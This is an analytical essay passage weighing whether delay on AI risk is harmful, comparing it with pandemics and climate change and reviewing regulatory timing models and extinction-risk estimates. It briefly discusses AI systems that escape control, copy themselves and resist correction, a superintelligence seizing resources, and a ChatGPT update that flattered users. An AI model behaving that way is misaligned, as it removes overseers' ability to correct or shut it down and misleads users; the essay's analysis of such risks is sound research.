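The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021. ChatGPT came out nineteen months later, while legislators were still negotiating, and they had to add rules for general-purpose models. The Act entered into force in August 2024. Its duties for "high-risk" uses, such as AI that screens job applicants, were due to start in August 2026. Days beforehand, an amendment postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). If the new dates hold, the first of these duties will apply more than six and a half years after the proposal.

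The first postponement alone lasts 16 months. If experimental efficiency kept doubling every 3.0 months, it would increase about 40-fold in that time (from 9-fold to almost 700-fold, given the confidence interval). The quality of final results would roughly double. The 40-fold figure is better treated as an illustration than a forecast, because it extrapolates well beyond the roughly ten months over which Jaffe and Sherburn observed the faster trend.

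The high-risk duties are also a slightly unfair example, because most of them have little to do with catastrophe. The duties on developers of general-purpose models matter more, and they began to apply in August 2025, four years and three months after the proposal. At that speed, a government that wanted new duties to apply from the start of 2030 would have had to propose them by autumn 2025.

This is the best argument for the first half of the lateness premise. It depends only on how long the law takes and how much AI will change in the meantime, so it doesn't need an analogy with a virus. Three things weaken it somewhat. Governments can move much faster than the EU did, as they showed with lockdowns in 2020, although they did so only after people had begun to die. A law can also stay useful while the technology changes. For example, a duty to test every new model before release would apply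 to models that nobody had imagined when legislators wrote it. Finally, the argument shows only that AI will be more capable by the time a law applies, not that it will do more harm.

### Why twice the capability is not twice the harm

In the outbreak formula, N is the number of infected people, so when N doubles, the harm roughly doubles too. None of the AI measures counts anything harmful. Whether a model that runs experiments more efficiently leads to a catastrophe depends on several things, including what people use it for, which safeguards it has, and whether defenders have equally good models.

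Each improvement in AI might let a few more people carry out a cyberattack, so that damage rises gradually with capability. In that case, there would probably be small disasters before large ones.

Or there might be a threshold. Imagine an attack with ten steps, each of which an AI system completes with the same probability, and suppose that one failure ruins the whole attempt. At 50% per step the attack succeeds about once in a thousand attempts. At 70% it succeeds about 3% of the time, and at 90% about 35%. An observer who tracked the success rate per step would see steady progress, while one who counted successful attacks would see nearly nothing and then a great many. (Real attackers can often retry a failed step, which would make the change less abrupt.)

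According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), a summary of Pachocki's article, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and groundbreaking mathematical results started with a model at about 0.76. OpenAI expects "further transformative capabilities" between 0.70 and 0.68. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the 2022 to 2025 rate, but less than five months at the rate since February 2026. If something dangerous appears at a particular level of loss, the recent acceleration would have removed most of the time to prepare for it, but nobody knows whether it does. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, remarked that no one had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss.

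More capable AI might also speed up AI research, which would bring further gains in capability sooner. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their three-month doubling time into an existing forecasting model, the AI Futures Model, its median date for superhuman AI moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation. It assumes that skill at small, easily scored problems carries over to research on a vastly larger scale.

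Because the link between capability and harm is unknown, a doubling time for capability can't show that delay is harmful in the way a doubling time for infections does. It can show that there may be little time left to learn what the link is. That seems too weak a basis for some policies, such as a ban, but a fairly strong reason to measure the link now.

### Who keeps the curve rising

A virus keeps spreading unless people act to stop it, whereas AI capability grows because a few companies raise money, buy chips and decide to train the next model. If they stopped, others would keep finding uses for the models already released, but the curve of new capability would flatten. The doubling times above therefore reflect what companies have chosen and been able to do under recent conditions, which could change in either direction. If gw is right about the backlog at OpenAI, it shows how one firm's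 difficulties and their solution can change a trend that looks inevitable.

AI companies now discuss the pace of progress as something they could control. Pachocki suggested that developers adopt common limits based partly on loss, with each promising not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic by publishing the company's own loss curve and discussing the drawbacks of loss as a measure. According to Lorica's summary, Anthropic is concerned that a limit on pretraining would push developers to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems, and that they could use the wait to find better training methods.

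This difference from a virus makes prevention easier in one way and harder in another. There is a point of control, which nobody had over Covid-19 once it was circulating. But using it requires someone to give up money or an advantage, and each company has reason to fear that its rivals won't. The outbreak formula doesn't include such decisions, so the pandemic comparison leaves out both effects.

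The exception would be an AI system that had escaped human control and could copy itself onto other computers. Its spread would not depend on anyone's investment, and the outbreak formula might describe it fairly well. But nobody has measured a doubling time for this kind of spread, and curves of model capability don't provide one.

### Sudden catastrophe and accumulating harm

How fast an AI threat grows depends on the type of catastrophe. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes "decisive" risks from "accumulative" ones. A decisive risk is an abrupt event that kills humanity or permanently damages its prospects. The standard example is a superintelligent system that pursues the wrong goal and seizes the resources it needs. An accumulative risk builds up as smaller harms, such as disinformation, cyberattacks, surveillance and lost jobs, interact. They weaken institutions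 and markets until a shock that a healthy society would have survived causes a collapse.

Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, treat the gradual loss of human influence as an existential risk in itself, one that would not require any single breakthrough in AI. *Why do we need social singularity?*, a 2026 critique of both accounts, points out that they assume AI will keep progressing without interruption while people lose influence. This is a weakness because mass unemployment might well cause a recession or a political revolt, and either could interrupt AI development long before the process ended.

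Climate change is the better comparison for accumulating harm. Both threats grow without an obvious first day, many people contribute for ordinary reasons, and each year of delay adds to something that is hard to undo, which for AI is society's dependence on it. An advocate can reasonably say that waiting for a disaster makes no sense when the danger consists of many individually tolerable changes. But climate scientists can measure the stock of carbon dioxide and know that each trillion tonnes causes roughly 0.45°C of warming, while nobody has a unit for lost human influence. The point of intervention also differs. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), which traces a path from automation to people who can no longer afford basic needs, places much of the work downstream of the developers, in managing how society adopts AI and ensuring that people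 can still support themselves.

A pandemic is the better comparison for a sudden catastrophe, and the outbreak formula would apply directly to a contagious pathogen designed with AI. Loss of control fits less well because AI capability is doubling before any disaster has started, whereas in February 2020 the disaster itself was doubling. A government that delays now is therefore delaying prevention, while governments in February 2020 were mostly delaying a response.

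The risk of delaying prevention is the chance that the catastrophe happens during the delay, which neither of the two formulas describes. If that chance were a constant 1% a year, each year of waiting would add about one percentage point of risk, and the risk would add up in much the same way as warming does. If growing capability doubled the chance every year, from 1% to 2% to 4%, three years of waiting would add about seven points, more than half of them in the last year. These percentages are invented, but they show that an advocate who claims the harm from delay on AI grows exponentially would have to establish that the yearly risk is multiplying, not just the capability.

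### "Think back to February 2020"

The best-known use of the pandemic comparison in 2026 was about speed. In February Matt Shumer, who runs an AI company, published an essay that spread widely online, and Fortune printed a shorter version. Shumer (2026), in *Something big is happening in AI*, asks readers to remember when a few people worried about a distant virus and everyone else found them odd, three weeks before the world changed. He thinks that AI is now in the same "this seems overblown" phase, and that what is coming is much bigger than Covid.

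Shumer's evidence is mostly personal. Shumer describes an app to an AI in plain English, leaves the computer for four hours and comes back to finished software that the AI has tested. Shumer thinks lawyers, accountants and other office workers are about to have the same experience, and that large disruption is possible by the end of the year.

The Fortune version therefore advises individuals to pay for the best models, spend an hour a day experimenting with them, build up savings, be careful with debt and lean towards work that is hard to automate. In the terms used here, these steps are partly preparedness and partly resilience, and none of them lowers the chance that AI does harm. Shumer writes that even most people in the industry have almost no influence over what happens, because a few hundred researchers at a handful of companies are shaping the future. An advocate of prevention could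 instead treat that as a reason to regulate, since a few hundred people are easier to regulate than eight billion. The harm the essay describes is lost work, so it does not directly support the claim that an AI catastrophe would come too fast for governments.

The same day, Coogan objected in *AI Is Not Covid* that infections follow a logistic curve, growing exponentially at first, then slowing and leveling off as the virus runs out of people to infect. This is correct, but it barely weakens the comparison. When a logistic curve has reached 1% of its eventual total, it is still growing 99% as fast as an exponential one, and a person in February 2020 would have gained little from knowing that the curve would eventually bend. The objection would matter more if someone knew where AI's growth would level off. Coogan doesn't claim to know, and thinks there is room for enormous growth.

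The more important objection in the reply is that, while anyone could catch Covid-19, AI's effects will meet "bottlenecks all over the place" that give people time to adjust. It gives the examples of patients who still want a human surgeon and parents who won't leave their children with a robot. Shumer had conceded part of this, writing that regulation, liability and institutional inertia would slow adoption in some industries and "buy time", though not permanently.

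Chilson and Frazier (2026), replying to Shumer in *Something big is happening in AI*, object that opening an essay with a pandemic that killed millions will frighten people, and that frightened voters push legislators to restrict a technology that helps anyone with a smartphone. They would rather see tax credits for AI training and laws that protect people's right to use AI. Their warning about fear is reasonable, but it isn't evidence about how fast AI is developing or how dangerous it is. They also answer Shumer's point about a small number of companies by saying that everyone can build things with AI. This confuses users with producers, since only a few firms can train the models that millions of people use.

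Bottlenecks are a good reason to doubt that most office jobs will vanish within a year or two. They would also slow the gradual loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues fear, because that loss happens only as fast as companies and governments hand decisions over to AI. They offer much less protection against sudden catastrophe. A hospital's purchasing rules can delay the use of an AI system on the wards for years, but they don't delay a person who wants help with a pathogen, or a system that has escaped its developer's control.

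## Checking whether a late response could still work

A threat can grow quickly and still leave room for a response. The second half of the premise about lateness is that once AI does visible harm, people could no longer stop or undo that harm. Stopping harm is different from undoing it, since a doctor can stop an infection without restoring a lost leg. Someone must also be able to act, which is easy to take for granted with climate change and pandemics but not with AI.

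### Stopping harm and undoing it

Because warming roughly stops once net emissions reach zero, late action on climate change can still keep the harm from growing. Undoing the warming is much harder. Forests and machines can remove carbon dioxide from the air, but nobody can yet do this cheaply on the scale of yearly emissions. Some losses from acting late would also last even if the planet cooled again, since extinct species would not return and ice sheets would not quickly regrow.

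Epidemics end, and societies usually recover. The Black Death killed perhaps a third to a half of Europe's people in the fourteenth century, and the population took well over a century to return to its earlier level. The influenza of 1918 killed tens of millions and faded within about two years. But many indigenous societies in the Americas never recovered from the combination of European diseases and conquest, and an engineered pathogen could be worse than any natural one.

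Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) point out in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* that lockdowns and border closures do the most good early in an epidemic, when officials know least about the danger. They think AI might follow the same pattern. But lockdowns begin after the first infections, so the example supports a fast response at least as much as prevention.

Most AI accidents so far have been recoverable, at least for society as a whole. In each of the following three cases, a company was able to switch the system off. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day in 2016, after users taught it to post racist messages. Uber suspended its tests of self-driving cars in 2018 after one killed a pedestrian in Arizona. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT within days because it flattered users too much.

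This record is weak evidence about loss of control because, by definition, nobody can simply switch off a system that has escaped control. If the system could also copy itself and resist correction, there might be no one left who could respond. The record is also biased, since nobody would survive an extinction to record it. On the other hand, a system might escape while it was still fairly limited. Security teams might then be able to find and remove it, as they do with other harmful software, and governments could shut down the data centres it ran on. How well a late response would work depends heavily on how capable AI is when the first serious failure happens.

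So far, accidents have also happened separately, which makes recovery easier. Kolt and colleagues point out that many products now rely on the same few models, so one defect can appear in all of them. Failures can also spread between connected networks, as when a power cut disrupts the internet and the disruption causes more power cuts. People would then have to respond while the tools they needed were failing.

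### The value of keeping an option open

A government that clears a forest for farming can't get the same forest back, but if it leaves the forest standing, it can still clear it next year. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that a government that expects to learn more about the forest's value should count this flexibility as an extra benefit of preservation. The benefit exists even if the government cares only about the average outcome, not about risk.

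Economists call this benefit "quasi-option value", and OECD's *Quasi-option value* illustrates it with a forest whose worth people will discover later. Keeping the forest is worth 320 in total if it turns out to be valuable and 60 if it turns out to be ordinary. Clearing it after the wait is worth 140 in either case. If the two outcomes are equally likely, promising now to keep the forest forever is worth 190, the average of 320 and 60. Waiting is worth 230, the average of 320 and 140, because the government can keep the forest if it turns out to be valuable and clear it otherwise. Clearing the forest immediately is therefore the right choice only if it is worth more than 230, not just more than 190.

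For AI, this looks like an argument for delay. A company can release a model next year instead, but it can't recall one that people have downloaded. However, the OECD notes that delay gains nothing when more time would not reduce the uncertainty. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed that information arrives with time, whether or not anybody develops the land, but some of what people need to know about AI may come only from building and using it.

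### Why policies can be hard to reverse too

The same reasoning can favour delaying regulation. A policy may force companies to scrap equipment or build things they can't use for anything else, and they won't recover what they spent if the danger turns out to be small. A government that waits can still decide not to impose those costs.

Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, gives an example in which these two kinds of irreversibility almost cancel out. A policy that would end a source of pollution costs $2 billion and has an expected benefit of $2.5 billion, so an ordinary cost-benefit comparison would favour adopting it at once. But in ten years people will learn whether each tonne of pollution does 50% less or 50% more damage than they now expect, and if it does less, the policy isn't worth its cost. When 2% of the pollutant disappears naturally each year,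 waiting is better by $87 million. When only 1% disappears, the damage lasts longer and acting now is better by $162 million. Pindyck gives a figure closer to 0.5% for greenhouse gases, and with that rate in the same formula, acting now is better by roughly $330 million.

In this example, uncertainty is a reason to wait, although people often call it a reason to act. If each tonne might do either no damage or twice the expected damage, waiting is better even at the 1% rate, because the policy would be a bigger mistake if the pollutant were harmless. Pindyck assumes that damage rises in proportion to the amount of pollution, which would not be true of a catastrophe that begins at some threshold. The economist Charles Sims writes that sunk costs and political inflexibility often affect the best policy more than irreversible environmental damage does, and he re-examines this result for a case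 with a tipping point.

AI regulation could be hard to reverse. Companies might move abroad, a new agency might outlive its purpose, or a country might lose a technical lead that it can't regain. People would also lose the benefits AI would have brought during the delay. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, emphasizes this last loss. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom supposes that superintelligent AI could cure ageing and raise a person's remaining life expectancy from 40 years to about 1,400. On those assumptions, launching it immediately would increase average life expectancy if the chance of it killing everyone were below 97%. When Bostrom allows safety to improve with time, the best delay is usually still less than ten years.

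The result depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure and on counting only people alive today. Bostrom notes that even very long delays can be right if future generations also count. In *full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström classes the paper as accelerationism, a position he calls abhorrent, although Bostrom favours a short pause before full deployment in many scenarios. One can reject Bostrom's numbers and still accept that some losses from delay are permanent, since a patient who dies waiting for a treatment can't benefit from it later.

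### Acting now or waiting, in numbers

Suppose acting now to prevent a catastrophe costs 10 and always works, the catastrophe would cost 1,000, and there is a 5% chance that the danger is real. Experts disagree widely about that chance. Waiting reveals whether the danger is real. If it is, people spend 10 on a late response, which works with probability q.

People who wait spend the 10 only in the 5% of cases where the danger is real, which comes to 0.5 on average. In those same cases the response fails with probability 1−q and they lose 1,000, which adds 50(1−q). The expected cost of waiting is therefore:

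0.5 + 50(1−q)

Acting now is better when waiting costs more than 10, which happens when q is below 0.81. If a late response would work nine times out of ten, waiting costs 5.5 and is the better choice. If it would work half the time, waiting costs 25.5, and acting now is much better. With these inputs, an advocate of early action only has to show that a late response would fail more than about one time in five, not that it would be hopeless.

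The table changes one input at a time.

| Change to the example | Acting now is better if a late response would work less often than |
|---|---|
| No change | 81% |
| The chance of danger is 1% | 1% |
| The chance of danger is 2% | 51% |
| The chance of danger is 10% | 91% |
| Action costs 30, early or late | 43% |
| Action costs 60, early or late | Never better |
| The catastrophe costs 10,000 | 98% |
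| Late action costs 100, early action still 10 | 90% |
| Early action works only 60% of the time | 41% |

The answer changes most easily when the danger is unlikely or prevention is expensive. If the chance of the danger is 1%, acting now is hardly ever better than responding later, but at 10% it nearly always is. An expensive measure, such as a long ban, may not be worth taking now even though a cheap one, such as required safety tests, clearly is.

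The example relies on several assumptions:

- Early action always works.
- Waiting reveals the truth, and does so before the catastrophe.
- Nothing bad happens during the wait, and a late response costs no more than early action.
- People can't recover any of the cost of early action.
- They must choose between full action and none.
- They care only about the average cost, and 1,000 is a fair measure of the catastrophe.

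The first assumption favors prevention the most. If early action can fail too, it has to be at least 19 percentage points more likely to work than late action to be the better choice. Nobody has shown such a gap for most proposed AI measures. Suppose early action would work 30% of the time, for example because researchers don't yet know how to control advanced AI. Acting now is then better only if late action would work less than 11% of the time.

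The second assumption favours waiting. Suppose a warning comes in time in only 80% of the cases where the danger is real, and the response then works 90% of the time. Waiting would then cost 14.4 on average, so acting now is better, even though the response looks reliable. The assumption that people can't recover any of the cost of acting also favours waiting. If they could get half of it back when the danger turned out not to be real, acting now would be better for any q below about 0.9. This is a good reason to prefer rules that expire unless legislators renew them.

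### Adopting a technology that may do lasting damage

The example offers only two choices, but governments can also let a technology spread slowly. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) ask how slowly it should spread. In their model, each of the economy's many sectors uses either an old technology or a new one that improves faster. The new one may turn out to have harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If it does, every sector that uses it suffers damage, and some can't switch back. Their example is schools, which might be unable to give up language models even after it became clear that the models harm learning. The damage is proportional to the technology's quality, because a more capable tool does more harm when people misuse it.

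Nobody knows at first whether a disaster is coming, but every year without one makes it less likely. In the paper's numerical example, the chance starts at 20%, and if a disaster is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. The chance falls to about 8% after 20 quiet years and about 3% after 40. A sector should adopt the new technology once the immediate gain exceeds the expected loss from a disaster, including the chance of being stuck with the damage. The sectors with the least potential for harm therefore adopt it first, and the rest follow at an increasing pace as people become more confident.

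When damage is one to five times a sector's output and half of the sectors cannot switch back, full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year and the old one by 2%. If the new technology grows by 3.8% a year, it takes almost 60 years. Faster growth slows adoption because the potential damage grows faster too, and because more of the benefit lies in the distant future, so a short delay gives up only a small part of it. This result holds only if the damage is large. In sectors where the damage would be smaller than the output, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner, though still gradually.

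In the model, unregulated companies adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt it in the wrong sectors first, since AI-generated disinformation, for example, could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media platform. Taxes that differ by sector could correct both problems, but a government would need detailed knowledge of the damage to set them. A simpler policy is to keep the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until people know more. Acemoglu and Lensman prove that some version of this policy is always better than no regulation in their model, if companies in every sector bear less than the full damage.

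The model therefore supports gradual deployment, starting where mistakes would do the least harm. It gives much less support to a pause in training new models, because it assumes that the technology improves at a fixed rate whatever people do, and that they choose only whether to use it. It also assumes that damage is limited to the sectors that have adopted the technology. That is reasonable for dependence on AI, but it fits a sudden catastrophe badly, since one could also kill people who had never used AI.

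### Learning by using AI and learning by waiting

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn about the danger just as fast whether or not anyone uses the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, shows that this assumption matters a great deal. In Gans's model, people discover harm only by using AI, and more use makes discovery more likely.

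Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods but has a 30% chance of being harmful, in which case it also does damage of 4 per period. Using it loses 0.2 per period on average, so a government that could learn nothing would reject it. But if full use in the first period reveals whether the system is harmful, the government can withdraw a harmful system and keep a safe one. On average, the government then loses 0.2 in the first period and gains 0.7 in the second (ignoring any discount for time), so faster adoption is better. If it could not withdraw the system, it would lose an average of 0.2 in both periods. Gans finds that limited use can still be worthwhile when adoption is irreversible, as long as the danger isn't too likely. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, published by Project Syndicate, Gans recommends small-scale experiments instead of a pause, to find harms while people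 can still limit them.

People probably learn about AI in both ways. Companies released chatbots and found out that users would rely on them for emotional support, but researchers can improve their methods for inspecting models without anyone training a bigger one. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, June 2026 version) combines the two. In its model, a company decides at each date how far to scale up a technology that is either beneficial or harmful, and it can't scale the technology back down. The company learns something whether it scales up or waits, but scaling up may lock in harm and waiting postpones any benefits.

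The company is more willing to gamble than society, either because it doesn't bear all the harm or because it would get an unusually large share of the gains. A regulator doesn't know exactly what the company wants or what it has privately learned. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the regulator's best protection against the worst case is an "adaptive speed limit", a cap on the scale of the technology at each date that changes as public evidence comes in. The regulator sets the cap at the scale it would choose if it ran the technology itself, and doesn't tax the company below that cap.

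The main idea of the proof is that if the company goes slower than the cap allows, it probably has bad news that the regulator lacks. The company is less cautious than the regulator, so anything that makes it hold back would have made society hold back too. The regulator therefore has no reason to push it towards the cap. Going slower also makes it possible to stop at a low level if more bad news arrives. When the technology can take only a finite number of levels, the adaptive limit is also the only policy that both has this guarantee and would never give the regulator reason to replace it later.

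In this model, a pause is a temporary speed limit of zero. It makes sense if people would learn enough by waiting to justify the lost benefits, or if they could use the time to make the technology safer, a possibility Koh and Sanguanmoo add as an extension. The length of the pause should depend on what people learn, so a fixed end date fits the model poorly. Gradual deployment fits it well if the regulator reviews the evidence before each increase and is prepared to refuse one.

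Koh and Sanguanmoo think the 2023 open letter, which asked for a pause of at least six months, was premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and building them has taught people a lot. What people learned is a good reason, but the lack of harm is a weaker one, because a gamble with a 5% chance of disaster turns out fine 19 times out of 20. Whether the letter was right depends on what people knew in 2023 and how much they would have learned during the pause.

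The model doesn't show where the limit should be or how to enforce it. It includes only one company, so it leaves out the possibility that a rival could overtake that company during a pause. It also assumes that halting is still useful after bad news arrives. If the first bad news were an AI system that nobody could control, the option to halt would be worth nothing.

### Pausing early or late

Neither model determines when a pause should begin. Gan (2026) studies this question in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, defining catastrophe as irreversible loss of human control. In Gan's model, some of the danger comes from running an AI system and grows with every month of use. The rest comes from training a more capable system, and a pause in development removes only this part. The pause makes people safer in the long run only if researchers use the time to learn how to protect against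 later systems.

A late pause lets researchers study more capable systems, and they may learn faster from them. But it can't undo a catastrophe that happened before it began. Gan therefore examines a plan in which an AI company first puts all its computing power into safety research and then resumes development at the normal pace. One version of this plan reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 8%, but customers lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years. These figures rest on the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI, and on a guess about how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured.

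Bostrom prefers to develop AI quickly and pause briefly just before full deployment, when safety work would be most productive. He and Gan disagree partly about when the danger starts. In Bostrom's model, most of the risk comes at launch, so there is still time to pause once the system exists. In Gan's model, people are already at risk while a company is training and running the system.

The AI Futures Project wants a much longer delay. In July it proposed postponing superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026), partly by slowing research and partly by requiring AI companies to be more transparent. The transparency could matter as much as the extra years, because outsiders would learn little by waiting if they couldn't see what the companies were finding.

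## Comparing the evidence behind each warning

The choice between acting now and waiting can depend on whether the chance of a catastrophe is 1% or 10%. The premise about size also depends on that chance, along with how large the loss would be. Few people dispute that human extinction would be an enormous loss, so the argument about AI is mostly about the probability. Climate scientists, epidemiologists and AI researchers estimate probabilities in very different ways, so a 5% estimate from one field may deserve far more trust than the same estimate from another.

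### Checking old climate projections

A climate model calculates how the planet's temperature responds to more heat-trapping gas in the air. The underlying physics is well established, but the most persuasive evidence for the models comes from checking projections published decades ago against what happened. *Evaluating the performance of past climate model projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) compared 17 projections from between 1970 and 2007 with the temperatures that followed, up to the end of 2017, and found that ten matched closely.

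A modeller has to guess how much greenhouse gas people will emit and then calculate how the planet will respond, and some of the misses came mostly from the first step. James Hansen's 1988 projection was too warm largely because people emitted less methane and fewer CFCs (gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans) than he assumed. Hausfather and colleagues therefore also compared each model's warming with its "forcing", the change in the balance between the energy the Earth absorbs and the energy it sends back to space. Temperature rises roughly in proportion to forcing, so this comparison shows whether a model got the planet's response right even if the modeller guessed the emissions wrong. By this measure, 14 of the 17 agreed with observations.

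The modellers could not have fitted their results to temperatures that nobody had yet recorded, so this test is hard to pass by luck. RealClimate (2019), a blog by climate scientists, concludes that the models are mostly right for the right reasons. It adds that climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a given increase in carbon dioxide, is still uncertain.

The test covers only the global average surface temperature. It can't show how many people a hotter climate would kill, or whether ice sheets would collapse past some threshold. Someone who warns that climate change could end civilisation therefore has much weaker evidence than someone who says that temperatures will keep rising. A warning about AI catastrophe resembles the first claim rather than the second.

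### Counting past pandemics

Epidemiologists have no equation for the next pandemic, but they do have a record of earlier ones. Influenza caused pandemics in 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009, and Covid-19 followed in 2020. Five pandemics in the 109 years from 1918 to 2026 comes to about 4.6% a year, or slightly more than one chance in three over a decade. (This leaves out AIDS, which spread over decades. Including it would raise the rate.)

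Five events are so few that, even if the underlying rate never changed, the record would be compatible with anything from about 1.5% to 11% a year. The rate has probably changed, since people travel more and keep more livestock than in 1918 but also have better vaccines and surveillance. The five events also differed greatly in size, from a few hundred thousand deaths in 2009 to tens of millions in 1918.

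The historical record shows that pandemics happen and that some kill millions, and no theory of viruses is needed to see this. The record is much less useful for judging the risk from engineered pathogens, because no one has released one that caused a pandemic on the scale people fear. A warning that AI will help somebody build such a pathogen therefore rests partly on argument, and citing Covid-19 isn't enough to support it.

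### What researchers and forecasters estimate for AI

No AI system has come close to killing everyone, so there are no past cases from which to calculate the risk. Estimates come instead from arguments about how advanced AI would behave, tests of existing models, surveys of researchers and forecasters' judgement.

In the largest survey, Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 researchers in late 2023 who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals. The median answer was 5% when they asked how likely future advances in AI were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power for humanity. The median was 10% on a separate question about the same outcome resulting from people's inability to control advanced AI.

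These answers are inconsistent, because any catastrophe that fits the second description also fits the first, so the second can't be more likely. Different respondents answered the two questions, so nobody had to contradict themselves, but mentioning a specific cause seems to have made the outcome easier to imagine. The survey is good evidence that many people in the field are worried, but it doesn't help much in choosing between 5% and 10%.

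A forecasting tournament in late 2022 produced lower figures. Over several months, the Forecasting Research Institute had AI experts and "superforecasters", people with training and a strong record in predicting events such as elections, try to persuade each other. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who report the results in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), consider the tournament the best exercise of its kind. At the high end, Geoffrey Irving puts the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50% in his TIME essay *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026). Irving was until recently chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models.

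| Who | Outcome | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers in the 2023 survey | Extinction or similar loss of power, from AI advances | Median 5% |
| AI researchers in the 2023 survey, other question | The same, from inability to control AI | Median 10% |
| AI experts in the 2022 tournament | Extinction from AI by 2100 | Median 3%; middle half from 0.25% to 12% |
| Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament | Extinction from AI by 2100 | Median 0.38%; middle half from almost zero to 1% |
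| Irving, 2026 | Death of everyone because of smarter-than-human AI | About 50% |

The estimates vary partly because the questions differed. Permanent loss of power is a broader outcome than extinction, and the estimates don't all have the same end date. But the two tournament groups answered the same question, and their medians still differ by a factor of eight.

Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive also change a lot. In the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published in November 2026, every author thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed development. Previously, even the author who expected it soonest had given only a 50% chance of its arriving before 2029. The blogger jefftk (2026) responded in *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* that the appropriate reaction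 is to tell developers to stop.

This revision concerns capability, and a shorter timeline doesn't by itself make catastrophe more likely. The forecasters changed their minds mainly because of an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one company, and they were right to respond to new evidence. But a government that had planned around the earlier dates would have lost about two years in a single update. It would be sensible to plan for a range of dates and expect the next update to move them again.

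### Narayanan and Kapoor's case against the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that estimates of extinction risk from AI should play no part in public policy, because a government that limits people's freedom owes them reasons they could reasonably be expected to accept. A forecaster's hunch is not enough to justify a ban on releasing open models, for example, since the ban would take something valuable from many people. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people can assign probabilities to unique events, and they don't object to forecasting as research.

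They then consider how a forecaster could convince a sceptic. An insurer can predict car accidents from past accidents by similar drivers, but AI extinction has no such reference class. People have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people, but none of these helps to estimate how likely anyone is to build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

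A forecaster could also calculate the risk from a theory, as astronomers do for asteroids. They can extrapolate the frequency of large impacts from thousands of observed small ones, and estimate how big an impact would have to be to ruin harvests worldwide. This works because an asteroid strike is a purely physical process. The risk from AI depends on inventions and political decisions that no one knows how to model this way.

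That leaves personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". They read the tournament participants' reasons and found ordinary speculation, such as that AI might accidentally wipe out humanity by cooling the planet to make computers run better. They also note that few participants changed their minds, although the organisers paid them to persuade each other.

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments can't simply trust the forecasters with the best records. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1% and so greatly exaggerates the rarest risks. If the events' true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to tell the two apart with one common scoring rule, and about a trillion with another.

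The thought experiment is less damaging than it looks, because nearly all of its events are common ones on which the two forecasters agree. A test using rare events would tell them apart much faster. If the second forecaster gave 1% to each of 500 unrelated events and was right, about five would happen, and the chance that none did would be below 1%. But someone who forecasts rare floods or coups well might not forecast AI well, so the argument about reference classes still holds.

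Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who believe that AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. One widely used scoring rule gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns 0% to an event that then happens, which encourages unsure forecasters to choose the upper part of their range. In a note, they add that such rules reward forecasters for reporting the mean of their range, which can be well above the median. This last point is weaker, because the mean is the right figure for calculating expected harm. If a risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 9.9%, the overall chance of catastrophe is 5%.

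They worry that officials will base a cost-benefit calculation on a guess. With billions of lives at stake, even a 1% chance of extinction seems to justify stopping AI development, so the whole case for a drastic policy rests on a number that no method supports. They would accept forecasts of more ordinary things, such as effects on jobs, and policies that do some good even if the extinction risk is negligible. They reject restrictions on AI development because they expect such restrictions to increase the risk.

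### How far the objection reaches

A reader who commented on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out a problem with that last step. If the risk can't be estimated, nobody can be confident that restrictions would raise it. Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of proof on those who want to limit freedom, which is a defensible principle of government but isn't evidence about how large the danger is.

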